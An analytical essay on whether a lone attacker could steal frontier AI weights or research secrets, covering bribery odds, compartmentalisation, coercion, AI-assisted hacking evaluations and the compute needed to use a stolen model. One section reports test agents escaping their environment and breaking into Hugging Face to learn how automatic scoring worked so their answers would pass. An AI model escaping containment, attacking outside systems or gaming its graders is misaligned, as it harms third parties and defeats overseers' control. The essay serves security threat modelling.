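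A closer commercial parallel is Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. In May 2025 it disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-support staff to copy customers' personal details for use in scamming those customers. The theft affected less than 1% of its monthly users. Coinbase had noticed some of the staff viewing records without a business reason and dismissed them, but the data had already been taken. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information about them, and estimated its costs at between $180 million and $400 million.

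So bribery works even against a company that has good reason to expect it. But the bribed staff could sell only what their jobs let them see, which did not include passwords or the keys that control customers' money. A bribed support worker at an AI company would similarly lack access to the model's weights.

The people who can read the weights are also harder to bribe than support agents. There are far fewer of them, they are paid far more, and many own shares in the company, which they could lose along with their careers. A billionaire could offer more than they would lose, but a very large offer for a copy of a dangerous model is alarming in itself. An employee who would sell secrets to a rival might refuse to help somebody who wants to kill people, so the buyer would have to hide his purpose as well as his identity.

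He also can't keep asking until somebody agrees, because each refusal may end in a report to the security department. Suppose that each employee he approaches has a 5% chance of accepting and a 30% chance of reporting him, and otherwise says no and keeps quiet. The chance that somebody accepts before anybody reports him is:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) = 0.14

These percentages are invented, but the formula shows that employees' willingness to report him matters as much as their honesty. If only 10% would report him, his chance rises to 33%, even though the employees are no more corrupt.

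An employee with a grievance or a cause may not need a bribe. Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, was recruited through her political views. An attacker with a popular cause could recruit this way more easily than keti's attacker, who values harm for its own sake and would find few sympathisers.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Bribery and hiring look more promising if the target is know-how instead of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could obtain algorithmic insights in a study published in July 2026. They took 38 from RAND's work on weights, changing some, and added six. Five of the six require no hacking: learning from former employees, getting staff to reveal secrets in conversation, watching or listening from outside a building, doing so from inside, and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder. The sixth involves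 tampering with a model's training data.

Computer security controls files, machines and connections, so it can slow down the transfer of a two-terabyte model until stealing it takes weeks. But a description of a new training method might be only a thousand characters long, and an engineer can memorise it and leave the building without copying anything. According to participants in the study's workshop, even an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A former employee may not realise that something they know is a secret.

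The researchers also cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers tried to pick up sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment did not test AI developers, and "sensitive information" is much easier to find than a valuable research secret. But it shows how little skill this sort of theft can take.

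The 20 experts who took part in the May 2025 workshop in San Francisco gave attacks that work through people the highest priority and rated them highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Three of the experts specialised in such attacks and only one was an expert in AI research, so the panel was better placed to judge how secrets leak than how much a thief could do with them.

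The study sets out five insight security levels, each meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number. Each level adds measures to those of the levels below it and to RAND's earlier measures for protecting weights. The table lists only the measures that concern staff and what they know.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Main additions for staff and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Confidentiality agreements that cover insights |
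| 2 | Skilled individuals | Sharing only with teams that need to know; security training; exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with access lists; screening of new staff; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Most state operations | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights; travel rules; searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | The highest-priority state operations | Government-style clearance; no remote work; no staff shared between top compartments |

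The central principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge among staff so that few people hold all of it. This works even when the company has failed to spot the traitor, because that person can give away only one part. It also multiplies the work of anybody who is buying secrets. If a complete method is split among three compartments, the briber from the earlier example needs a recruit in each before anybody reports him:

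0.14 × 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.003

The attacker's chance of success falls from 14% to about 0.3%. Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents he took were available to a wide range of Google employees and contractors. The jury convicted him, but if his lawyers were right about the documents, dividing access more strictly would have left him much less to copy.

Compartments reduce productivity, however, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts disagreed about whether the added security was worth that loss. The companies' own AI tools can also undo the division, since a coding assistant with access to everything may reveal one team's secrets to a member of another, even if that employee wasn't looking for them.

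Know-how is the easiest thing for an insider to take, but the weights are more useful to a lone attacker. A developer can keep the weights in a few places, with a few people in charge of them.

### Physical force

keti thought that companies might not be prepared for an attacker who, not caring about prison or death, breaks into a building or coerces staff. Security specialists have at least thought of both. Both RAND studies list extortion and armed break-ins among the routes. But most of the physical defences that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add for insights, such as detecting intruders at the perimeter and sensing when somebody tampers with a server rack, come in at level 4. A company that prepared only for criminals and insiders could reasonably leave them out, so keti may be right that some developers would not be ready.

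Physical intrusion has also worked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention attackers who posed as janitors to get at computers in the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui. But they got in by being inconspicuous, which takes patience more than a willingness to die. Open force has worked too. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country, and they could take their time because there was nobody to stop them.

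An individual with a gun would have perhaps minutes before the police arrived, and copying the weights takes hours even over a fast connection. Stealing the hardware would work no better if the model is spread over many machines or the stored files are encrypted. The developer would know at once that someone wanted the weights, and could disconnect the systems that held them. An armed break-in is a poor way to get a usable copy, and RAND's lowest score for it seems right even for a fearless attacker.

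Threatening an employee is a better plan, because the victim can go to work as usual and the company may notice nothing. Some criminals go much further than threats. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ledger and demanded a ransom. Police freed him within two days.

A coerced employee is an unreliable accomplice because they have every reason to raise the alarm as soon as they feel safe. The attacker needs them to stay silent until the model has been copied. An alarm after that comes too late to prevent the theft, but it could still stop the attacker from using the model. Doing anything with it takes time, electricity and a lot of computers, and the police would now be looking for the attacker. Being arrested would prevent the attacker from running the model, even if they didn't mind going to prison.

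Someone indifferent to death may also lack the patience that the plan requires. One commenter on keti's post cited a study that found mass shooters almost always had a violent and traumatic background, a short period of crisis and ready access to guns. Somebody in a short crisis doesn't spend years getting close to an AI company. keti agreed but replied that among eight billion people it might take only one exception. That is a fair argument that such a person could exist, but it doesn't make force any more effective for them.

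Not caring about being caught helps an attacker most if they have an ordinary job at the developer. Companies deter their staff partly through the threat of punishment, and Ding took steps to avoid discovery. An employee who doesn't mind being identified the next day can skip most of those precautions. The developer is then left with only the defences that prevent the copying or stop it while it is under way.

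### The 50% for a core team member

The critic in the forum quarrel guessed that somebody on the core development team might have as much as a 50% chance of obtaining AGI. For copying the weights, that could be too high or too low, depending on whether any one person at the company can read all of them and move them out alone. Ding copied documents for a year while he was an employee, but documents are easier to take than weights. Still, some developers don't promise security against certain insiders, so the figure is hard to dismiss.

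The critic also thought that there were "maybe a few hundred" people in the world worth considering. Suppose 300 people have this kind of access, and one in 10,000 of them would ever try to steal a model to do harm. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one person succeeds is about 1.5%. If one in 1,000 would try, it is about 14%. The danger from people already inside therefore depends mostly on how few of them would try, and there is no good way to measure that in so small a group.

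keti's claim is about somebody who has the intention already, and for that person the sum is simpler. At 50%, an outsider needs only a 2% chance of getting into such a position to have a 1% chance of taking the weights. A gifted engineer with ten years to spare could well have a better chance than that, while the critic, with no relevant skills, would not. If the insider's chance is really 10%, the outsider needs a 10% chance of getting the position, which very few people have.

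The businessman can try to get around that requirement by paying an insider. Suppose he can find out who has access. If he has a 14% chance of recruiting one of them, as in the earlier example, and his recruit then has a 50% chance of getting a copy of the weights out, his chance of obtaining them is 7%. If the developer requires a second person's approval to copy the weights, he has to recruit two people before anybody reports him, and his chance falls to 1%.

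## Is the time needed to learn the skills still a barrier?

A lone attacker has to learn the skills that the businessman can buy. In *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, keti thought a capable person could learn them and might have decades to train, while the critic, who found only theft and extortion "(sort of) easy", didn't expect to learn them in twenty years.

Events since 2021 have weakened both positions. keti's attacker has decades to train only if nobody builds a model worth stealing in that time. Anthropic announced Mythos, arguably such a model, less than five years after keti's post.

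A short deadline hurts slow learners most. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that somebody builds AGI, which would end the race that keti's attacker wants to win. An attacker who needs ten years to become proficient then has a 74% chance of being ready in time (0.97¹⁰). If the yearly chance is 20%, that falls to 11% (0.8¹⁰), while somebody who needs only three years has a 51% chance (0.8³). The deadline matters less to a thief who only wants a copy of a leading model, because a thief who misses this year's model can try to steal next year's, though the developer may have better defences by then.

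Some people do learn quickly. The teenagers in Lapsus$, the group that stole Microsoft's source code, can't have had decades of practice. Their example supports keti's view that a capable person can become proficient, though the critic may still have been right about their own case.

The critic's position is weaker now because a person no longer has to do all of the hacking. An AI agent is a model that works through a task on a computer by itself, running commands and reacting to the results. If an agent can carry out a break-in, its user may need to know little more than what to ask for. An agent is also unlikely to keep the stolen model for itself, as the critic warned a hired hacker might.

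### What AI did for beginners

The most careful test of whether AI makes up for missing skill is a randomised trial that RAND ran for the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of tasks on practice systems (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half could use leading models of the day, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

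AI helped less than one might expect. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for participants with a technical background. Nearly everybody failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences in completion were statistically insignificant, so they could easily be due to chance.

An insignificant result in a trial of this size doesn't show that AI is useless to a novice. Suppose that 80 of the participants were novices, divided equally between the two groups, and that about half of them finished the chain. The gap would have to reach about 22 points to pass the usual test of significance:

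1.96 × √(0.25/40 + 0.25/40) = 0.22

A real benefit of 10 or 15 points would usually have escaped notice.

The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than it improved their work throughout. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of beginners using AI agents in hacking contests, also found that the agents made it easier to start by providing a structure to follow. Getting started is an obstacle for somebody like the critic, but it is a small part of robbing an AI company.

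The same research group then repeated the exercise with an AI agent in place of the beginners. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using models available to the public in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that nearly all the human participants had failed to solve in the eight hours they had. Running the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and had to step in only when a process got stuck.

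At that price, the $10,000 that RAND allows a skilled individual (OC2) would pay for the whole set 500 times over.

The models in the retest were newer than those in the trial, and they could act as agents, whereas the trial's participants had used models as chatbots and had to carry out the advice themselves. The retest can't separate the effects of these two changes, but the distinction makes little difference to an attacker. If users don't have to understand the advice, a trial that measures how well people follow it is a poor guide to what they can now achieve.

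The retest has weaknesses too. Researchers operated the models, so the claim that novices could do the same is an inference, though a plausible one. One model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved it time and money and may make some of the results look better than they should. A bigger problem is that the practice systems had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need people who can detect and respond to an attack, because the simpler tests are becoming too easy to be informative.

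### A 32-step attack with nobody defending

The challenges in RAND's two studies are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI also uses them. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

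Each of these challenges tests a few skills in isolation, but an attacker who wants model weights has to complete many steps in the right order. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps, from first surveying the network to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

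AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts a month later. Ten attempts are too few to put much weight on the rise from three to six. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out ahead by at least that much nearly one time in five by chance. However, the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which the earlier version had never finished, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview.

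A model must be very reliable at each step to finish such a long sequence at all. If all 32 steps are equally hard and the model can't recover from a failure, finishing three times in ten requires a 96% chance of success at each step, and finishing six times in ten requires 98%:

0.963³² = 0.30

0.984³² = 0.60

These figures are only averages, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again. But they show how a small improvement in a model can turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

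The same arithmetic also works against the attacker once somebody is watching. AISI's simulated networks were small and vulnerable. The model started with access to the network, so it didn't have to get in from outside. The networks had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and AISI didn't penalise the model for doing things that would have set off an alarm. Suppose a defender has a 5% chance at each step of noticing the attack and stopping it. A model that would otherwise finish 60% of the time now finishes about 12% of the time:

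0.6 × 0.95³² = 0.12

If the defender has a 10% chance of catching the model at each step, the model finishes about 2% of the time. That detection rate is invented, and AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The result is good evidence that a model can supply the technical skill for a long attack, but very weak evidence that it could do so unnoticed.

AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that it was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

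Compare this with a person's rate of learning. In two years of study, a gifted beginner might become a competent hacker. If the length doubled every 4.7 months over the same two years, the tasks that an AI model could do alone would become 34 times longer:

2^(24/4.7) = 34

Someone with no talent for hacking might do better to wait two years than to study for two years, if they could get access to the models available by then.

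AISI doesn't present the trend as a forecast. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and it has timed few people on those six. The newest models complete them nearly every time, so AISI can no longer use the set to find where those models start to fail. But AISI also limits how much text a model can process in each task so that it can compare models over time, and the models would do better without the limit. The exact rate is uncertain, but AISI's evidence consistently points to a doubling time of months.

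### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without a human choosing the target. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model, when the agents got out of their test environment and onto the internet. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged the incident on 21 July.

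Unnamed people familiar with the matter told reporters that the hack took "mere hours", and that even a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks for a similar attack, according to Business Standard. The comparison is a rough judgement, because nobody set a human the same task. Other accounts suggest that the whole operation lasted longer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face described an intruder moving through several of its internal systems over a weekend. "Hours" may be accurate for the central part of the break-in, but the whole campaign took days, which is still faster than the couple of weeks estimated for a human.

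Much of that speed came from the number of agents. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated the incident at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. If each of the 700 worked for only one hour, they would have done 700 hours of work, compared with about 80 for a talented hacker in two working weeks. The agents could have been much less efficient than the human and still have finished sooner. Hugging Face's records of the attack contain more than 17,000 events, which is a lot of activity for an intruder trying to stay hidden.

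The agents' coordination is better evidence about the skill barrier than their speed is. At Hugging Face, the agents decided for themselves what to do next. A novice with a powerful tool would otherwise have to make those decisions, and a long intrusion would plausibly go wrong at that point. The agents also shared what they had learned and divided the work, and one of them often assigned jobs to others. Forlini reports that within hours of one agent finding a way to get data out, hundreds of others were using it.

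OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking challenges, some perhaps impossible, and they had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems as intended. According to METR and Redwood, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could make their answers look legitimate. No human attacker would have wanted this, but the attack shows that agents can pursue a distant goal through a long series of steps.

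A private individual couldn't have bought the models OpenAI was running. They lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products, because the company had meant them to stay in an isolated test. Some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI sells to customers, and an unreleased research prototype led the effort.

The target also differed from the one keti had in mind. Hugging Face exists to share models with the public, and it found no evidence that the agents had tampered with those models. A frontier developer's unreleased weights should be harder to reach than the datasets and credentials the agents got, though how much harder depends on the developer.

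The person best placed to repeat the attack is an employee of a frontier developer, who may be able to run unreleased models with reduced safeguards on the company's own computers. OpenAI's handling of the incident gives reason to doubt that a developer would notice this quickly. Its monitoring didn't alert the researchers running the test, and the company didn't learn until 20 July that its own agents were responsible, a week after the attack peaked and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring.

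### One attacker and many victims

Individuals have also used ordinary commercial AI to attack many organisations at once. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code for large-scale theft and extortion. The hacker affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 from them, according to The Japan Times (2025). Anthropic's own account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant* (2025), says that some demands exceeded $500,000. The hacker used the AI to help make tactical and strategic decisions as well as to do technical work.

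Anthropic called this hacker "a sophisticated cybercriminal", so the case shows how much more a skilled person can do with AI, but doesn't show whether an unskilled person could have done the same. The same Anthropic report describes someone with only basic coding skills who used AI to produce ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it to others. Writing a harmful program for sale is much easier than running an intrusion, but a few years earlier this person would probably have needed help from a better programmer.

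A case from early 2026 comes closer to the critic's level. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking criminal used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network, in more than 55 countries, or about 15 firewalls a day. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes the attacker as unsophisticated and attributes the campaign's success to basic gaps in the victims' security. eSecurity Planet's *AWS Threat Intel Finds 600+ FortiGate Devices Hit* reports that Amazon believed an individual or a small group was responsible.

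Six hundred victims don't prove that the skill barrier has gone, because an attacker who doesn't care which organisations they break into can try many and succeed against only the weakest. Suppose a method works on one organisation in a thousand. Someone who tries it on 600,000 organisations gets 600 victims, but someone who needs to get into one particular company has a 0.1% chance. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and presumably none of them is among the worst defended in the world. The firewall attacker showed limited ability against hardened systems, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026).

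Cases like these become public because a company noticed them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers more operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Attackers who hide their purpose well, or who run an AI model on their own computers, are less likely to appear in such reports. The published cases may therefore make AI-assisted attackers look clumsier than they are.

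### Refusals and restricted models

Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with attacks. Of the participants with AI in the RAND trial, half met at least one refusal, and one in five needed three or more follow-ups. Refusals slowed them down, which may be part of the reason that AI helped so little. But keti's attacker has months or years, and is unlikely to give up after three refusals.

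Refusals can also hinder the victim of an attack. When Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to analyse the records of the July attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own machines. An attacker can do the same, but open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones.

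Restricting access to the strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, is a more serious obstacle than refusals, even though a few outsiders got round it. But the restriction will eventually stop working if other companies sell equally capable models to the public. Within about a month, GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's 32-step attack. And Sperisen and colleagues didn't need a restricted model to solve the challenges that had defeated people in the RAND trial.

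An AI agent carries less risk of betrayal than the hired hacker whom the critic feared, but if the attacker uses a commercial model, the company running it can also read their requests. Somebody who used Claude to attack Anthropic would be sending the plan to the victim. They could use a competitor's model, but the competitor also looks for misuse and may report it. It is unclear how well this monitoring works, since the extortionist had reached at least 17 organisations by the time Anthropic published its account.

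### What an unskilled attacker still lacks

Someone who doesn't understand hacking can't properly supervise an agent that hacks for them. They may not realise that its next action will set off an alarm, or that the files it has found are an old test version of the model. Such mistakes don't matter on a practice system, where the agent can keep trying until it succeeds, but at a company with a security team, a single mistake may end the attempt and lead the police to the attacker.

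Some evidence suggests that experienced people get more out of these tools. Hack The Box, which runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't in a three-day contest of 36 challenges. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, but less-skilled teams had weaker results, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). This was not a randomised trial, so the teams with AI may have differed from the others in more than their tools. The result also differs from that of the RAND trial, in which novices seemed to gain more than technical participants. The two results could both be true if AI helps beginners most with easy tasks, where they would otherwise get stuck at the start, and experts most with hard ones, where they can tell good advice from bad.

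Better agents should need less supervision, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that the best ones already need little. But attackers also lack things other than skill. The critic pointed out that only certain people are in the right place to eavesdrop, and an AI agent doesn't put an attacker in that place or give them a job at the developer or a friend on the core team.

RAND's 2024 scores rise only a little from an amateur (OC1) to a skilled individual (OC2) and much more at OC3, which suggests that skill alone adds little. An agent that makes an amateur as good as a skilled individual therefore helps them only slightly on this scale. Hundreds of agents working together might also replace some of the ten professionals in an OC3 operation, which would help the amateur more, but the businessman could rent the same agents in greater numbers. The scores predate agents of this quality, so they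 probably understate what a lone attacker can do today.

Consider somebody like the critic, who faces all five stages of a theft, from getting in to moving the copy out. Suppose that without AI the chance is 5% at each of the first three stages and 10% at each of the last two, where the developer concentrates its defences:

0.05³ × 0.1² = 0.00000125, or one in 800,000

Now suppose that an AI agent raises the first three chances to 50% and does nothing for the last two:

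0.5³ × 0.1² = 0.00125, or one in 800

These percentages are all guesses. In this example, AI makes the attacker a thousand times more likely to succeed, but the chance of success is still only about 0.1%. To get above 1%, the same attacker would need about a 30% chance of success at each of the last two stages, and those chances depend much more on the developer's security than on anything the attacker could have learned.

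## Would the attacker have the computing power to use what was taken?

Someone who steals a model's weights needs computers powerful enough to run it. A thief can rent these, but the attacker keti describes in *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* also has to overtake the companies that build AGI. Hijacked computers could supply the processing power, according to keti, who wouldn't have been surprised if an attacker had more of it "for a time" than the competing organisations.

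keti treats computing power as a single requirement, but the cost depends on what the thief wants to do. Running a stolen model takes a server or two. Retraining it, for example so that it stops refusing requests, may take a few dozen servers for a week. Building a better model than the developer's next one takes many thousands of chips for months.

### Running the model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, so the best guide to the cost of running one is a large model that anybody can download. Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The weights consist of 1.05 trillion numbers, called parameters, which take up 1.05 terabytes at one byte each.

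Models of this size run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The H200, a GPU that the American company Nvidia makes for data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server holds eight of them:

8 × 141 gigabytes = 1.13 terabytes

That is just enough for the weights, but it leaves only about 80 gigabytes of working memory for the requests that the model is processing. Somebody who wants to use the model seriously needs two of these servers. At the end of November 2026 an H200 rented for $6.88 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). For 30 days, the two servers would cost about $79,000:

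16 × $6.88 × 24 × 30 = $79,258

There are cheaper ways to run the model. Nvidia's newer B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so one server of eight can hold the whole model with memory left over. All the examples in Mistral's instructions use eight GPUs. The older H100 has only 80 gigabytes but costs much less to rent. An attacker could also compress the weights to about half a byte per parameter, usually with some loss of quality. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, the compressed file is about 610 gigabytes, and Mistral asks for four B200s, or four of the even newer B300s, to run it.

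| Version of the model | GPUs | Total memory | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 1,050 gigabytes | 16 H200s | 2,256 gigabytes | $79,000 |
| Full, 1,050 gigabytes | 8 B200s | about 1,440 gigabytes | $55,000 |
| Full, 1,050 gigabytes | 16 H100s | 1,280 gigabytes | $34,000 |
| Compressed, 610 gigabytes | 4 B200s | about 720 gigabytes | $27,000 |

These costs are rough because measures of GPU rental prices differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the H100 cost $2.74 an hour by one measure of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Prices have also risen since January, by 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, so an attacker renting either chip would have paid less than half as much at the start of the year.

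RAND assumes that a skilled individual (OC2) can spend $10,000 on the whole operation, which would rent the cheapest option in the table for 11 days. It assumes that a crime syndicate (OC3) can spend $1 million, which would rent the same option for three years. The rent is therefore an obstacle for a hobbyist but a minor expense for the businessman.

A closed frontier model may be much larger than Mistral Large 4. If it were five times the size and the cost rose in proportion, the thief would pay about $137,000 to $396,000 a month. The thief would also have to get the model working without the developer's help, which can be difficult even with a published model. Mistral warned that its previous large model, with 675 billion parameters, could be challenging to run efficiently, and said it hadn't had time to make the model work with one popular software library. A thief who had taken the developer's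 code as well as the weights would find this easier.

Some people have compressed Mistral Large 4 much further. Lautier lists versions of between 233 and 378 gigabytes, which would fit in an Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. Nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the model loses. But a thief who could accept the loss might run a stolen model of similar size at home, without renting computers from a company that could notice.

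Running one copy is cheap, but getting the most out of a model can be expensive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe large gains on complex problems from letting models use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer. An attacker may also want many copies working at once. About 700 AI agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face. Suppose that one server of eight B200s can keep 50 agents busy, a figure chosen only for illustration. The attacker would need 14 servers, and a week would cost about $179,000:

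14 × 8 × $9.52 × 24 × 7 = $179,128

Stealing a model for ordinary work makes no financial sense. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens that Large 4 generates, so $27,000 would buy nearly 13 billion tokens from the company. For the extra expense, the thief gets a model that nobody else can monitor or switch off.

### Retraining it

A stolen model will still refuse many dangerous requests until the thief retrains it. The computing power this takes depends on the method and on how much the thief wants to change. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* describes a technology company that wanted 128 H200s to train a 300-billion-parameter model and to fine-tune it (adjust it once it already works). At $6.88 an hour each, 128 H200s cost about $148,000 for a week. A model 3.5 times as large might need 3.5 times as many H200s, which would cost about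 $520,000 for the week.

That figure is probably far too high for removing refusals. The company wanted the same machines to train a model from scratch, and common shortcuts adjust only a small part of the weights. But even the high figure is within the businessman's reach.

Making the model more capable is harder than making it more obedient. Mistral trained Large 4 further for the three weeks between its preview and its release. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of completing tasks through a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%, according to Lautier. Mistral had the staff, practice tasks and computers to do this. A thief might have the money for the computers but would still need the staff and practice tasks.

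### Building a better one

Gerke, in *Large 4*, reports that Mistral used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs to train the model. If they cost as much to rent as B200s, the bill would be about $26 million a month:

3,800 × $9.52 × 24 × 30 = $26,046,720

Three months would cost $78 million, not counting salaries, data and failed experiments, and the resulting model would still be behind the frontier. Lautier notes that Large 4 ranks only fifth among open-weight models on a general index of ability, and Gerke says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are well ahead of it in software development.

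The thief's rivals have far more computing power than Mistral used. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) counted 200,000 GPUs at Colossus, xAI's data centre, in March 2025, and developers have built larger data centres since. Renting 200,000 GPUs, even at the low price of an H100, would cost about $425 million a month, if anyone had that many to rent. A few billionaires could afford to compete at this level for a while, but they would then own a frontier developer, as Elon Musk does, and have less reason to steal from one.

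A thief who has code or a training method but no weights would face a similar bill to train a model, though a better method would reduce it. If the compute needed for a given result still halves every eight months, a method eight months ahead of what everyone else knows would cut the $78 million to $39 million, which hardly any individual could pay either.

The exception is methods that use less computing power to improve a model after its main training, and these are becoming more valuable. Bengio and colleagues write that improvements increasingly come from this later stage, and Mistral made large gains with three weeks of further training.

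In 2020 Bergal observed that smaller teams were close behind the large organisations and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. Mistral, for example, trained Large 4 on about a fiftieth as many GPUs as Colossus had in March 2025. But compute has become more expensive for small teams in 2026. Asianet Newsable reports that even the A100, a six-year-old GPU, costs more to rent than it did in January.

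### Hijacked computers

keti's answer to the cost was to use other people's machines. On raw processing power alone, the idea is less far-fetched than it sounds. An H100 can do roughly 1,000 trillion calculations a second in the number format common in AI training, so 200,000 of them can do 200 million trillion. If an ordinary laptop manages two trillion, it would take 100 million laptops to match them.

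In 2024 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up 911 S5, a network of hijacked home computers with more than 19 million internet addresses. The FBI's director said it was probably the largest such network ever. If each address had been one laptop, the network would have had about a fifth of the processing power of 200,000 H100 chips. If each had been a gaming computer doing 50 trillion calculations a second, it would have had almost five times the power of those chips.

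But processing power isn't enough to run a large model. Even the compressed version of Mistral Large 4 takes up 610 gigabytes, and a typical home computer might have eight gigabytes to spare. The attacker would have to spread the model over 77 computers, and every token would have to pass through all of them in turn. If each transfer over the internet takes 50 milliseconds, one token takes almost four seconds:

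77 × 0.05 = 3.85 seconds

A reply of 1,000 tokens would take the hijacked computers more than an hour. A proper server that writes 50 tokens a second would be nearly 200 times faster, so work that an agent could finish on it in an afternoon would take the hijacked computers about a month. The attacker could have many groups of 77 computers working on separate tasks, and their combined output could be large. But each task would still be slow, and would stall whenever one of the 77 owners turned off their computer.

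Training is harder still, because the machines have to keep exchanging updates to the model. In the order that Shanghai Metals Market describes, each server has eight network cards that transfer 400 gigabits a second each, or 3,200 in total. A home connection might upload 20 megabits a second, which is 160,000 times slower. One of these servers could send a full set of changes to a 1.05-terabyte model in less than three seconds, while the home connection would need nearly five days, and training takes many thousands of these exchanges.

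Researchers have found ways to train models with much less communication between computers. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the help of volunteers' computers around the world. This is good evidence that models can be trained on computers that are far apart. However, INTELLECT-2 is about a thirtieth the size of Mistral Large 4, and Prime Intellect started from an existing open-weight model. The volunteers also wanted the project to succeed, whereas the owners of hijacked computers would want to find out why their machines were running hot and slow.

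Hijacked home computers could run many small models, each of which fits on one machine. But they are poorly suited to running a stolen frontier model, and an attacker would have no realistic chance of using them to overtake the company that made it.

### Renting or stealing cloud capacity

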